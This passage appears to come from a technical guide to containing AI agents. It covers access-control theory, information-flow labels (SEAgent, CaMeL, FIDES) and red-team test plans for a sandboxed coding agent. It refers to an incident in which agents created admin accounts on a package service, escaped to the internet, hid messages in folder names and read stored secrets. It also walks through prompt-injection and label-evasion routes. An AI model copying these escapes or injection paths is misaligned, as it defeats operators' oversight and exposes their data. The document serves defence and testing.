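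Engineers have studied a related problem in networks of computers that organisations approve one at a time. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) presents an algorithm that checks whether an attacker could pass data improperly across such a network without defeating any computer strong enough to be trusted with that flow. If the classes of data form a single scale, the algorithm runs in O(CD² + LD) time for C computers, D classes of data and L links. With a fixed number of classes, doubling the number of computers and links roughly doubles the running time. A computer can therefore analyse a large network quickly, and most of the difficulty lies in mapping the network completely.

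### What happens when rights can change

The calculation above assumes that the map stays the same, but services can change it by creating accounts, issuing credentials and starting other services. In the incident, agents created administrator accounts after OpenAI had set up its sandboxes. It is harder to determine whether any series of such changes could eventually give an agent a forbidden right.

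*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents access rights in an access matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a process, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. The system changes through commands, which check whether certain rights are present and, if they are, can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects.

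One of Harrison and colleagues' examples closely resembles an agent using a service. A process can read a file indirectly if it has permission to read through another process that may read the file. The command for this adds the read right to the first process's cell and then deletes it. They count even this brief grant as a leak, because data could move while the right is there.

A command leaks a right r when it adds r to a cell that did not contain it. A starting configuration Q₀ is safe for r if no sequence of commands from Q₀ can lead to a leak of r. The researchers proved that safety is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every system and every starting configuration whether the configuration is safe for r.

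The proof constructs a protection system that imitates any Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each subject represents one cell of the tape. Its rights over itself record the symbol in that cell and, if the machine is currently reading the cell, the machine's state. Commands change these rights to imitate the machine's steps and create another subject when the machine needs more tape. The system leaks one chosen right exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always decide safety could therefore always predict whether a Turing machine would reach its final state, which is known to be impossible.

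Despite the theorem, a team may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues found that the problem is decidable if commands cannot create anything new, though deciding it probably takes exponential time in general. It is also decidable if each command performs only one operation, but they considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected two errors in the original paper, including one in a proof about single-operation systems, but the general theorem still stands.

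The paper suggests removing reliable subjects from the matrix before running the safety test, because the owner of a file can usually share it, and a test that includes the owner will almost always find a possible leak. To apply this to an agent, a team has to decide which services are reliable. A team that removed Artifactory from its analysis because it was a trusted internal service would have missed the agents' main route out. Services should stay in the analysis unless the team has good reason to believe that even a hostile caller could not misuse them.

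### The take-grant model

Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes a more restricted model in which an algorithm can always decide whether a right can spread. The model represents the system as a graph whose arrows carry rights, including two special ones called take and grant. All changes follow four rules:

- A subject with the take right over a node can acquire any right that node holds.
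- A subject with the grant right over a node can give that node any right the subject holds.
- A subject can create a new node and hold any rights over it.
- A subject can give up its own rights over a node.

For example, if an agent has the take right over a package service that has the right to contact the internet, the agent can take that right and contact the internet itself. If the team removes the agent's take right and no other suitable path exists, the agent can never acquire the right to contact the internet, no matter how many new nodes it creates.

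Because the rules are fixed, whether a right can spread depends on certain patterns of paths in the starting graph. An algorithm can check for these patterns in time proportional to the size of the graph. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) introduced the method.

This efficiency sacrifices detail. The take rule lets a caller acquire any of a service's rights, so it cannot easily represent a broker that inspects each request and opens pull requests only as drafts. A team can estimate cautiously by drawing a take arrow to every service that a hostile caller might control. This may produce false alarms, but if the map is complete, finding no path to a forbidden right is reassuring.

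Bishop also distinguishes a safe model from a secure system, which requires both a safe model and software that implements it correctly. The model for OpenAI's package service could have looked safe, with agents holding only ordinary rights, but a flaw in the software would still have let them become administrators.

Information can spread even when no rights are transferred. Bishop includes a rule called "post", under which one subject writes to an object and another reads it, like a mailbox, and neither needs any rights over the other. Artifactory's storage worked this way for agents in separate containers. If the team had drawn the storage as a node, with arrows from every run that could write to it and to every run that could read from it, the map would have shown that the runs were not fully isolated.

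### Repairs to shared services

Each run should receive its own credential, which covers only its task and expires when the task ends. If runs share a credential, the service can't distinguish between them, and the team can't revoke one run's access without interrupting the others. The launcher should issue the credential, because an agent that chose its own identity could impersonate another run.

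This repair works only if the service refuses requests from callers who have not logged in. After OpenAI removed the shared credential, agents could still get tokens anonymously from the rebuilt Artifactory, and the tokens lasted a year. Separate identities also cannot stop agents from communicating through storage they are all allowed to use.

A program that installs libraries only needs to download files, so GitLab recommends blocking its access to the package service's administration, configuration and token-renewal functions. The parser job's proxy rules for the mirror already do this. Blocking these functions also makes attacks easier to notice, because the program never requests administrative functions during normal work.

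The agent could still exploit a flaw in the download function. Permitted requests may also have unexpected side effects. OpenAI found that after it restricted agents' requests, they used folder names for messages. The team should test whether a supposedly read-only request can change anything that another run can see.

**Limits on the service's own egress.** A package service should be able to contact only the collections it serves. The events after 6 July suggest that this limit should be one of the first repairs. OpenAI had closed the known flaw, but Artifactory could still reach the internet, so one new flaw was enough to let the agents out. A separate firewall should enforce the limit, because agents that take control of the service can change any rule the service manages.

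The permitted collections may still supply malicious libraries, and requests to them can carry information out. The team must also restrict the service's connections inside the organisation. On 19 July, agents moved from Artifactory to the machine it ran on and then into connected cloud systems, where they read 956 stored secrets. An internet firewall alone would not have prevented this. GitLab advises treating any internal service that an untrusted job can reach as if it were exposed to the internet.

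**Runs should not share writable state.** Each run should get a read-only set of approved libraries and a private area for its own files, which the launcher deletes when the run ends. Only a separate, trusted process should be able to add libraries to the shared set. This would have prevented agents from leaving notes, keys or altered software for later runs through ordinary use of the service.

Keeping each run's downloads separate uses more storage and slows installation, because runs can no longer reuse files that other runs have downloaded. Runs may also still be able to pass small amounts of information to each other. For example, if the service displays how often each library has been downloaded, one run could change the counts and another could read them. Agents may also use outside storage. In July, they saved files in a stranger's account on another company's service, which they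 could reach once they had internet access.

**Authorization that carries the original caller.** Suppose a company's MCP server can open every customer record, and an agent is helping one support employee with one complaint. If the server uses only its own login, the agent can ask for anyone's record. The server should instead receive trustworthy information about the employee and the job with every request, and then limit itself to

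E = R_user ∩ R_job ∩ R_service.

The employee's rights keep the agent from opening records the employee may not see, and the job's rights further limit it to records the complaint requires. With the employee's rights alone, a hijacked agent could open every record the employee can.

The server must verify this information without relying on the agent. According to GitLab, one of Artifactory's flaws was that it renewed a token without checking its signature, so it accepted false claims about the caller's rights. The caller's identity must also reach every later service. If the MCP server sends the request to a database using a general login, the database can no longer apply the employee's limits. Queued jobs cause a similar problem, so a build system should store the original caller with each job and check that the caller still has permission when the job begins.

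Services such as the signing broker still need narrow exceptions to this limit. Including the caller's identity in a request also does not prove that the caller wanted the action. For example, a malicious message could lead the support agent to send a stranger the complaint record, which the employee, the job and the server may all have permission to open.

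## Stopping permitted tool calls from combining into a forbidden result

Suppose a company's policy lets its support agent read customer records and send email because the agent needs both to answer complaints. The company forbids sending records to outsiders, but no single call breaks that rule. One call brings the records into the agent's context, the text the model reads before choosing each step. A later call sends an email with the records in the body.

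A mistake by the model or an instruction hidden in a complaint could cause this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) calls such attacks emergent because the harm comes from combining authorised actions. The cascade rule cannot prevent these attacks because it limits each program's rights but does not track the data that programs pass on.

### Why checking each call is not enough

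A checker that evaluates each tool call separately doesn't account for what the agent did before. If it allows the agent to open a record and to email a customer, it also allows the agent to open a record and then email its contents to a customer. It can prevent this leak only by always blocking one of the two calls, which would also stop the agent's support work.

Rules that restrict a call's arguments, such as Progent's, help a little. The company could allow email only to known customers, but an attacker may be a customer and could still receive other customers' records. Searching each email for account details would miss a record that the model had paraphrased or translated.

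Another idea is to list the harmful sequences of tool calls and block them. Ten tools give 90 ordered pairs of distinct tools, 720 triples and 5,040 sequences of four. Twenty tools give 380 pairs and 6,840 triples. Someone would have to judge every sequence, and whether one is harmful often depends on the data involved. For example, the support agent reads a record and then sends an email when it is working properly. The system would also allow any harmful sequence that the list's author missed.

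Sorting the tools by what they can do is easier. OpenAI advises reviewing tools in combination as well as individually. It warns that a tool that reads sensitive data and a tool that sends data outside can together disclose that data, and that a shell combined with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls.

### Withholding part of the combination

In 2025 Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the most dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker who can get such an agent to read their text may be able to make it send them the private data.

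Later that year Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If the job needs all three, the agent should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

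The support agent has all three properties, so the company has to give one up.

| What the company withholds | How the agent then works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | An employee reads each complaint and writes the request in their own words | The employee still reads everything |
| Private records | The agent answers general questions only | It cannot resolve problems with an account |
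| Sending | The agent drafts replies and an employee sends them | The employee must check each draft for other customers' data |

This is the easiest remedy to check. For ten tools, somebody must answer three questions about each, making 30 judgements instead of 810. The result does not depend on the model or on software that tracks data.

However, the rule is coarse. A stranger's text can still lead an agent without private data to delete files, and an agent that reads no untrusted text can still email a record to the wrong person by mistake. Confirming that an agent has no way to send data is also hard, because even a request for a web page can carry data out. Many jobs, including this one, are useful mainly because they combine all three.

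### Refusing a call because of earlier ones

A history-based rule lets the agent start with all its tools but blocks some of them after certain calls. In the simplest version, the harness sets a flag when the agent opens a customer record and blocks external email while the flag is set. The block applies no matter how many other calls come in between, so one rule covers sequences of any length.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general system, SEAgent. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which a central policy, not the agent, determines what is allowed. Someone first labels each tool with what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are personal or untrustworthy. While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph with a node for each user, agent,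 tool call and database, and an arrow wherever information passes between them. Before each tool call, it searches the graph for a forbidden path.

One of SEAgent's rules blocks the email tool on any path that starts at a tool returning highly sensitive personal data. When the support agent opens a record, SEAgent adds an arrow from the database tool to the agent. If the agent then tries to send an email, the call would complete a path from the database tool to the email tool, so SEAgent refuses it. SEAgent would also refuse a reply that only acknowledged the complaint, because the graph shows that the agent received the record but not whether the email contains any of it. The company could have SEAgent ask an employee for approval instead, but almost every complaint would then trigger a prompt.

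SEAgent clears the graph after each round (one user request and the calls that follow) because a history that kept growing would eventually block everything. It has to clear the agent's context at the same time. Otherwise, an injected instruction could stay in the context and take effect in the next round, when the graph would no longer show its source. If a new request depends on earlier results, a separate model picks the relevant entries from a log, and SEAgent restores their text and their arrows in the graph.

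On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent 39.1% of the time and never against SEAgent. The researchers also measured how SEAgent affected the accuracy of tool calls, using 214 tasks from another benchmark, API-Bank. When they rewrote each conversation as a single request, SEAgent did slightly better than the unprotected agent on tasks with one tool or at least three, but worse on tasks with two, scoring 71.3% against the unprotected agent's 79.3%. On the original conversations, with the memory component running, average accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.3%. Most of that loss came from two-tool tasks, where accuracy fell from 74.4% to 50.0%.

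These drawbacks look small, but API-Bank seldom triggered the rules, so its results are little guide to a job like customer support, where the agent constantly mixes private records with strangers' text. SEAgent raised only two false alarms in the single-request test. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled untrustworthy, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in practice. That would remove the alarms, but it would also give attackers a way in, because anyone can edit Wikipedia. SEAgent can't label one article differently from another because its labels belong to tools and stay fixed while the agent runs. It also allows any call that no rule matches, so whoever writes the policy still has to anticipate each category of dangerous path, though not every individual path.

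### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow labels are more precise because they mark each piece of data. The system can then distinguish an email that contains a record from one that does not.

The rules come from a lattice model that Dorothy Denning published in 1976. A lattice is a set of labels with an order, written ⊑ and read as "may flow to". If a ⊑ b, data labelled a may go wherever data labelled b may go. Any two labels have a join, written a ⊔ b, which is the lowest label that both may flow to. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels.

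*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual two-level version for agents. For secrecy, public ⊑ secret, and for trustworthiness, trusted ⊑ untrusted. It follows that

public ⊔ secret = secret, and trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.

Combined data is secret if any part of it is secret, and untrusted if any part is untrusted. The system stops secret data from reaching a public place and untrusted data from reaching one that requires trust, such as a payment instruction.

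A plain "secret" label does not suit the support agent, since customers may see their own records. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that list the people who may read the data. The join of two labels is the intersection of their lists, because only someone allowed to read every source may read the combined result. For two customers, Ana and Ben, the labels are as follows.

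| Data | Who may read it | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's record | Ana, support staff | Trusted |
| Ben's record | Ben, support staff | Trusted |
| Ana's complaint | Ana, support staff | Untrusted |
| Reply based on Ana's record and complaint | Ana, support staff | Untrusted |
| Summary of both customers' records | Support staff | Trusted |

When data leaves, the system checks its label and allows an email only if every recipient is a permitted reader. The reply to Ana can go out, but the same email to a stranger can't, and the summary of both records can't go to either customer. A history rule would treat all of these emails alike.

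Costa and colleagues pair this reader rule with a trust rule, which allows a consequential call only if no untrusted data influenced it. They point out that the reader rule alone limits what an injected instruction can achieve but doesn't stop prompt injection. A hijacked agent could still send Ana a rude or misleading reply. The trust rule alone doesn't stop the model from leaking a record by mistake when no attacker is involved, because it treats whatever a trusted context leads to as intended. A company that worries about the model's own errors therefore needs the reader rule as well.

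A strict trust rule blocks even the legitimate reply to Ana, because the complaint influenced it. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, deal with this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions.

### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the data

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL around two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor that adds temporal logic to verify plans, describes the design. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in restricted Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns values, but cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools, and labels each value. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the policy.

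Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023, and CaMeL added the program and the labels. An injected instruction can change what the quarantined model returns, but it can't add a step to the program.

For the request "Answer Ana's latest complaint", the program would fetch the complaint and Ana's record, have the quarantined model write a reply, and send it to the address in the record. Suppose the complaint tells the agent to email every record to a stranger. The planning model never reads the complaint, so the program contains no such step. The quarantined model may follow the instruction and write a nonsensical reply, but the program would still send that reply to Ana. If a badly written program had also fetched Ben's record, the label on the reply would exclude Ana as a recipient, and the interpreter could refuse to send it.

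Attackers can still corrupt the values that the plan uses. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asks a CaMeL agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had put a different ID in the message, so CaMeL followed the plan correctly but gave access to the wrong person. A policy that accepted only trusted IDs would have stopped this, but it would also have refused the daughter's real ID, since that would have come from a message too. The homeowner would have to enter the ID personally, or the system would need a way to verify who sent the message.

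Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL was much more secure in earlier AgentDojo tests than defences that filter tools or mark untrusted text in the prompt, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. They also tested CaMeL against a published attack in which public text leads a database agent to open private data. The attack failed in all five trials and the agent still answered every ordinary query, but five trials are too few to rule out the attack succeeding fairly often.

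How many tasks an agent can still complete depends heavily on the policy. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completed. Without the checks, CaMeL protects the plan but not the data, so a company that wants to protect its records would have to accept the lower completion rate.

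CaMeL is also slower to run and harder to set up. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, because the programs it generates are longer than an ordinary tool selection. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one of its comparisons because a faithful version would have needed CaMeL's interpreter and policies written for the benchmark. A company with unusual tools would have to do the same kind of work.

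### FIDES: hiding data only when it would raise the label

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose one step at a time, as ordinary agents do. The context has a label, which is the join of the labels on everything the planning model has read. When a tool returns data that would raise this label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model process it and store the result in a new variable. It can also read the variable, but then the context takes on the variable's label and the policy may block later calls.

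In the records example, Ana's complaint goes into a variable. The quarantined model writes a reply from the complaint and Ana's record, and FIDES stores the reply in another variable with the joined label. The planning model then calls the email tool with Ana's address and the name of the reply's variable. Its decision to send and its choice of address are trusted, so the company can write a policy that accepts an untrusted message body as long as every recipient may read it. If the planning model had read the complaint itself, its next call would have counted as untrusted and the policy would have refused it.

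Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals, pairing each task with every attack goal in the same setting. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without policy checks, 21 against FIDES without checks, and none against FIDES with checks. None succeeded against the basic agent with checks either, so the checks provide the security. FIDES hides data in variables so that more work can continue under those checks.

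The following table gives the percentage of tasks each arrangement completed when nobody was attacking. The averages give the four settings equal weight.

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

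The paper emphasises that FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under the same checks. But it completed 34 points fewer than an unprotected agent, partly because GPT-4o often confused variable names. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the checked basic agent grew to 16 points. The gap with an unprotected agent may be smaller still with newer models.

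The security result also depends on perfect labelling. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. A company does not know in advance which fields an attacker will use, and an attack through a field wrongly marked as trusted would pass the trust rule.

FIDES is available in at least one product. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company had added it as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its software for building agents. In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports, and a malicious report contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post the contents publicly. The agent may read the file, but the result is labelled private, so the framework blocks the public comment. Developers can instead have the framework ask a person for approval. The announcement is evidence that developers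 can adopt FIDES, but it does not show that FIDES works well in practice, because it includes no data on how many organisations use the feature or how it has performed against real attackers.

Microsoft's version also treats an unlabelled data source as trusted and public. If the company forgot to label its customer database, the agent could email the records with no warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted. A team using the framework should set both labels on every tool and treat a missing label as an error.

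### When labels spread until the work stops

The most common complaint about labels is that they only become stricter. One untrusted message makes the whole context untrusted, along with everything the agent does afterwards. Microsoft acknowledges that after an agent reads a stranger's bug report, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless somebody explicitly drops the report. This can block most of an agent's work. In the FIDES test, the basic agent's completion rate on Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20% once checks were added.

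Much of the loss comes from tasks in which untrusted text determines the next step. Costa and colleagues put about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks in this group, but only 5% of the office tasks. Many of the banking failures were intentional. A typical task asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what happens in a prompt injection. A label rule can't allow the task and refuse the injection unless something marks the file as trustworthy. A person can approve the specific payment, or the company can accept that the agent won't do this work alone.

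Other losses are avoidable. In one Slack task, the planning model fetched a list of channels it did not need, and the list made its context untrusted. The support company could start a fresh session for each complaint, so that Ben's record never restricts the reply to Ana. It could also label individual fields instead of whole emails, since a mail server can authenticate a sender's address, and the address may then be trusted even though the body is not.

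Researchers are also trying to make the labels less restrictive. FIDES assumes that everything in a model's context influenced its answer. Costa and colleagues describe another approach that identifies which messages mattered and generates the answer again from those alone. The new answer takes only those messages' labels, so its own label can be less restrictive.

### When a summary hides where the data came from

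A model can turn a customer's record into a sentence that shares no words with it. Software that searches for known text would miss that sentence, but labels still work because they depend on the model's inputs. If the model had Ana's record in its context, its answer receives the record's label however it is worded.

The label can still disappear when the data leaves the part of the system that tracks it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, one to query a database, one to send messages, and one to coordinate them. They asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinator did not act on it, but the coordinator pasted the summary, with the injected text, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent took the request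 as an instruction from its user, so its planning model treated the injected text as trusted and added the email to its plan. The applicants' data leaked even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules for planning.

The researchers call this boundary laundering. They ran the agents without data policies, but a reader label would probably have been lost at the same point, because the messaging agent received the summary as ordinary text. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instructions, and the data arrives in variables with its labels attached. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The fix lowered task success, but only modestly for the strongest models.

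Boundary laundering could also undermine the Rule of Two. The support company might have one agent read complaints and records and another send email. If the second agent follows whatever text the first one writes, the two together have all three properties again. The same problem arises when an agent saves a summary to a file and reads it back the next day, so the storage has to keep the label with the text.

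### What the labels do not track

Data can also influence an action without becoming part of it. Suppose a plan sends an email only if Ana's account balance is above a certain amount. The email may contain nothing secret, but its arrival reveals something about the balance.

CaMeL tries to catch such cases by treating everything inside the "if" as secret. Garby and colleagues found a gap in this, based on a problem known since the 1970s. CaMeL raises a variable's label when the program changes the variable. If the program skips a change because of the balance, the variable keeps its public label even though its value now reveals the balance. They also found that CaMeL runs its plans inside a retry loop that it doesn't track. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and with enough retries an attacker could recover all of it.

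FIDES tracks the data passed to tools but deliberately ignores this kind of flow, in which an observer infers information from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing it would in practice ban calls with publicly visible effects once the agent had read anything secret. A simple history rule imposes that ban, and a company with very sensitive data may prefer it for that reason.

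Garby and colleagues propose a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value has a label and every operation passes it on. They used the proof software Lean to verify that secrets cannot influence public results, except through whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. This suggests that an agent can have a stronger guarantee without completing fewer tasks, although the evidence comes from one set of tasks.

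### Shells and screens

Labels work best when a tool's name and arguments make its effects clear. A tool called `read_record` returns a customer's record, so someone can label its result in advance. But a shell command can read any file, transform it, and send it elsewhere, and an agent that uses a computer through its screen only moves the pointer and presses keys. Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL and FIDES both assume tools with clear meanings, and that writing a policy about clicks and keystrokes makes no sense.

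ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, is one proposed way to stop permitted actions from combining into a forbidden result. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser eventually sends a web request that shows which action the agent is taking on which site. ceLLMate applies its policies to these requests using information from the website's developers, so its usefulness depends on developers providing it.

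For a shell, a team can give the whole sandbox one label. The team assumes that every program inside has read everything that entered the sandbox, and checks what leaves. In the parser job, the sandbox contains a private repository, so its permitted readers are the people with access to that repository. The agent can push to the job's branch under the reader rule because the same people can read the branch. The sandbox also contains libraries that strangers wrote, so it counts as untrusted, and a person must decide whether to allow a consequential act such as merging. The parser job's boundary already enforces both limits, so it is a coarse form of labelling.

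This method is harder to use with the support agent. If one sandbox held every customer's record, only support staff would be allowed to read its contents, so the agent couldn't send replies to customers. The company would need a separate sandbox for each complaint, containing only that customer's record.

### Who may remove a label

If labels can only become stricter, somebody must sometimes relax them. Security researchers call this declassification when it makes data less secret and endorsement when it treats untrusted data as trusted. Both create exceptions that attackers will try to trigger.

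In FIDES, the planning model can limit how much an exception lets through by restricting the quarantined model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit, too little to contain an injected instruction. A policy may therefore let the agent act on it. In the paper's example, the agent asks whether any recent email requests a meeting and creates a calendar event if the answer is yes.

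Even a one-bit answer can do harm, because an attacker who controls an email can choose the answer drawn from it. The harm is small if the answer decides whether to create a meeting, but much greater if it decides whether a refund is due. An attacker could also combine k yes-or-no answers to distinguish up to 2ᵏ possible values, so 14 answers are enough to reveal any four-digit PIN. The policy should therefore limit both the form of these answers and how many a run may use. Costa and colleagues left the constrained-answer feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so its effect on security remains unmeasured.

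Exceptions can also be hard to audit. Garby and colleagues object that when FIDES lets a short answer through, an auditor can't tell an intended exception from a leak. LLMbda requires the program to state each endorsement explicitly so a reviewer can find them all. It also proves that an endorsement affects only trustworthiness, so treating Ana's complaint as trusted, for instance, doesn't make her record any less secret.

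When a case can't be resolved automatically, the software usually prompts a person to decide, which brings back approval fatigue. Microsoft concedes that its prompts don't fully explain how labels led to a refusal. SEAgent gives users a button to always allow the same pattern. A support worker who pressed it to send one harmless reply could permanently allow data to flow from the customer database to email.

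The person responsible for the data should be the one who relaxes its secrecy label, in advance and for a narrow purpose. For example, the support company could write a small program that reads a customer's record and returns only the delivery date of their latest order. The owner of the customer database would approve the program once and specify that its result may go to that customer. The agent could then answer most questions about deliveries without opening a record.

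## Testing the boundary and watching it in use

The parser job now has rules for files, programs, destinations and outside services. Any of these rules could contain a mistake that nobody notices, because an agent doing its job properly seldom attempts what they forbid. So before the agent works on real data, the team has to attempt the forbidden actions itself and check that the boundary stops them.

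### A procedure for each prohibition

Karliner argues in SC Media that teams should test the whole system, not just the model. If the tester asks the agent to read a key and the model declines, the request never reaches the kernel, so the file rule isn't tested. Most of the tests should be short scripts that run in the same environment as the agent's commands and try the forbidden action directly.

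The tester sets up a copy of the job with the same launcher, sandbox and policy, but with a test repository and no real secrets. Marker files replace the keys, and each contains a different random string so the tester can identify it. The tester also owns the "unlisted" server and its domain name, so they can see both connections and DNS lookups. A second test repository and account stand in for a stranger's. If an attempt succeeds, the marker ends up somewhere harmless.

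The tester then takes each prohibition in turn:

1. Make the attempt with the boundary off and confirm that it succeeds. Otherwise a script with a misspelt file name would look like a successful refusal.
2. Repeat it with the boundary on, first directly and then through a started program, an outside service and a sequence of calls.
3. Check the result from outside the sandbox, for example by searching the server's log for the marker.
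4. Record which layer refused the attempt and compare it with the layer that should have.

The last step catches failures that another layer has hidden. If a test reads the marker in the home directory but the proxy blocks the upload, the file rule has failed even though no data has escaped. This failure is hard to notice when a layer records only "connection failed". GitLab's *Duo Workflow Flows should gracefully skip repo-level MCP configuration in sandbox mode* describes agents that kept trying to reach MCP servers outside their sandbox. Users lost time to the retries and struggled to tell expected refusals from real errors. Each layer should therefore include its name and the job's identifier in every refusal. OpenAI adds that operators should know what evidence would justify an exception.

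For the parser job, the table below gives 24 attempts.

| Forbidden result | Direct attempt | Through a started program | Through an outside service | Through a sequence of calls | What should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the home directory | The file tool opens a marker there | A project test opens the marker | A script asks the container manager to share the folder | One call links to the marker from the repository; another reads the link | Kernel file rules; the block on local services |
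| Contact an unlisted host | The harness requests a page from the tester's server | A project test looks up the server and tries to connect | A script asks the mirror for a library that only the tester's server offers | The install step leaves a process running, which tries to connect later | Network block and proxy; the mirror's firewall; the launcher |
| Change the build instructions | The file tool adds a marker comment | A Python script adds the comment | The broker receives a branch containing the change | One call writes an altered copy; another moves it over the original | Read-only mounts; the broker |
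| Use another repository | The harness asks the broker to push a marker there | A project test tries the push with the second account's token | The build automation runs a test that tries the same push | The agent opens a permitted draft, then tries to redirect it | The broker; the proxy; the build automation's network rules |
| Merge the fix | The harness asks the broker to merge | A project test sends the request to the code host | The build automation runs a test that tries to merge | A reviewer approves one version and the agent pushes another | The broker; the proxy; the code host's approval rule |
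| Loosen the agent's limits | The file tool edits the launcher's settings | A project test edits them | The broker receives a branch containing altered settings | One job leaves altered settings for the next | Kernel file rules; a launcher that reads only its own copy |

The attempts on the build instructions show why the indirect routes need their own tests. Git can record a changed version of a file without altering the copy on disk, so a read-only mount doesn't keep the change out of a branch. The broker described earlier limits only where the agent may push, so the team would have to extend it to check which files each commit changes. Until then, this test will fail and only the reviewer can catch the change.

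The row on the agent's own limits matters because settings files are easy to misplace. An earlier version of GitLab's documentation showed the sandbox's settings in a folder the agent could write to. GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* proposed a separate folder closed to the agent, and the current default configuration has one.

A tester should also try the services on the allowlist. GitLab offers an optional list of well over 100 recommended domains, including code hosts and cloud storage services, and warns that an agent could use them to send data out. The tester can open their own storage account at one of these services and check whether a marker arrives there. For the parser job, the tester should also put a marker in the fix itself. The policy allows this, so the marker will reach the branch, and the tester should record it as a remaining risk, not a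 pass.

OpenAI's guide lists eight kinds of failure to test, two of which are missing from the table. One is runaway execution, which the team can test with a script that starts too many processes or never finishes. The other is harmful text that persists into later tasks. To test for this, the team can have one job save a harmless instruction, such as one to add a marker word to the next pull request, and check that the next job never receives it.

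### Run the permitted work too

The tester also runs everything the policy permits: fetching the repository, installing or upgrading an approved library, editing the parser, running the tests, pushing the branch and opening the draft. If the boundary blocks this work, users will soon get around it. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed tools, and the quickest fix for a developer with a deadline is to switch the sandbox off.

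These runs must use the same configuration that people will use. In June 2026, a proxy fault stopped GitLab's agents from starting in new and uncustomised projects that used the default configuration with the sandbox on. Customised setups kept working. A recent change to the defaults caused the fault, so a team that had tested only its own customised project would have missed it.

Some runs should use the real agent, because a script cannot show how the agent reacts to an obstacle. Karliner recommends testing what happens when a task is blocked, a tool fails or untrusted content could redirect the agent. In the parser job, the tester could remove a library the tests need and refuse the request to install it. Ideally, the agent reports the problem and stops. If it searches for another source instead, the boundary may still hold, but the team has learned that a missing library is enough to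 make the agent look for gaps.

### When the sandbox never starts

All of this depends on the sandbox running, which isn't guaranteed on GitLab's Duo Agent Platform. The platform runs agent jobs, which GitLab calls flows, inside Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime. The sandbox applies only if the job's container image includes the runtime, the job runs on a GitLab runner (a machine that executes jobs), and the job has permission to create the separate views of users and files that the runtime needs.

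If the runtime is missing or cannot create the sandbox, GitLab runs the flow anyway by default and logs a warning. According to GitLab, the network policy then has no effect, and the job can contact anything the runner can. GitLab chose this fallback so that flows would keep working. But according to its guide to checking the sandbox, "A flow can run fine and still be unprotected." A finished job looks the same to a developer either way, and few people read the log of a job that succeeded.

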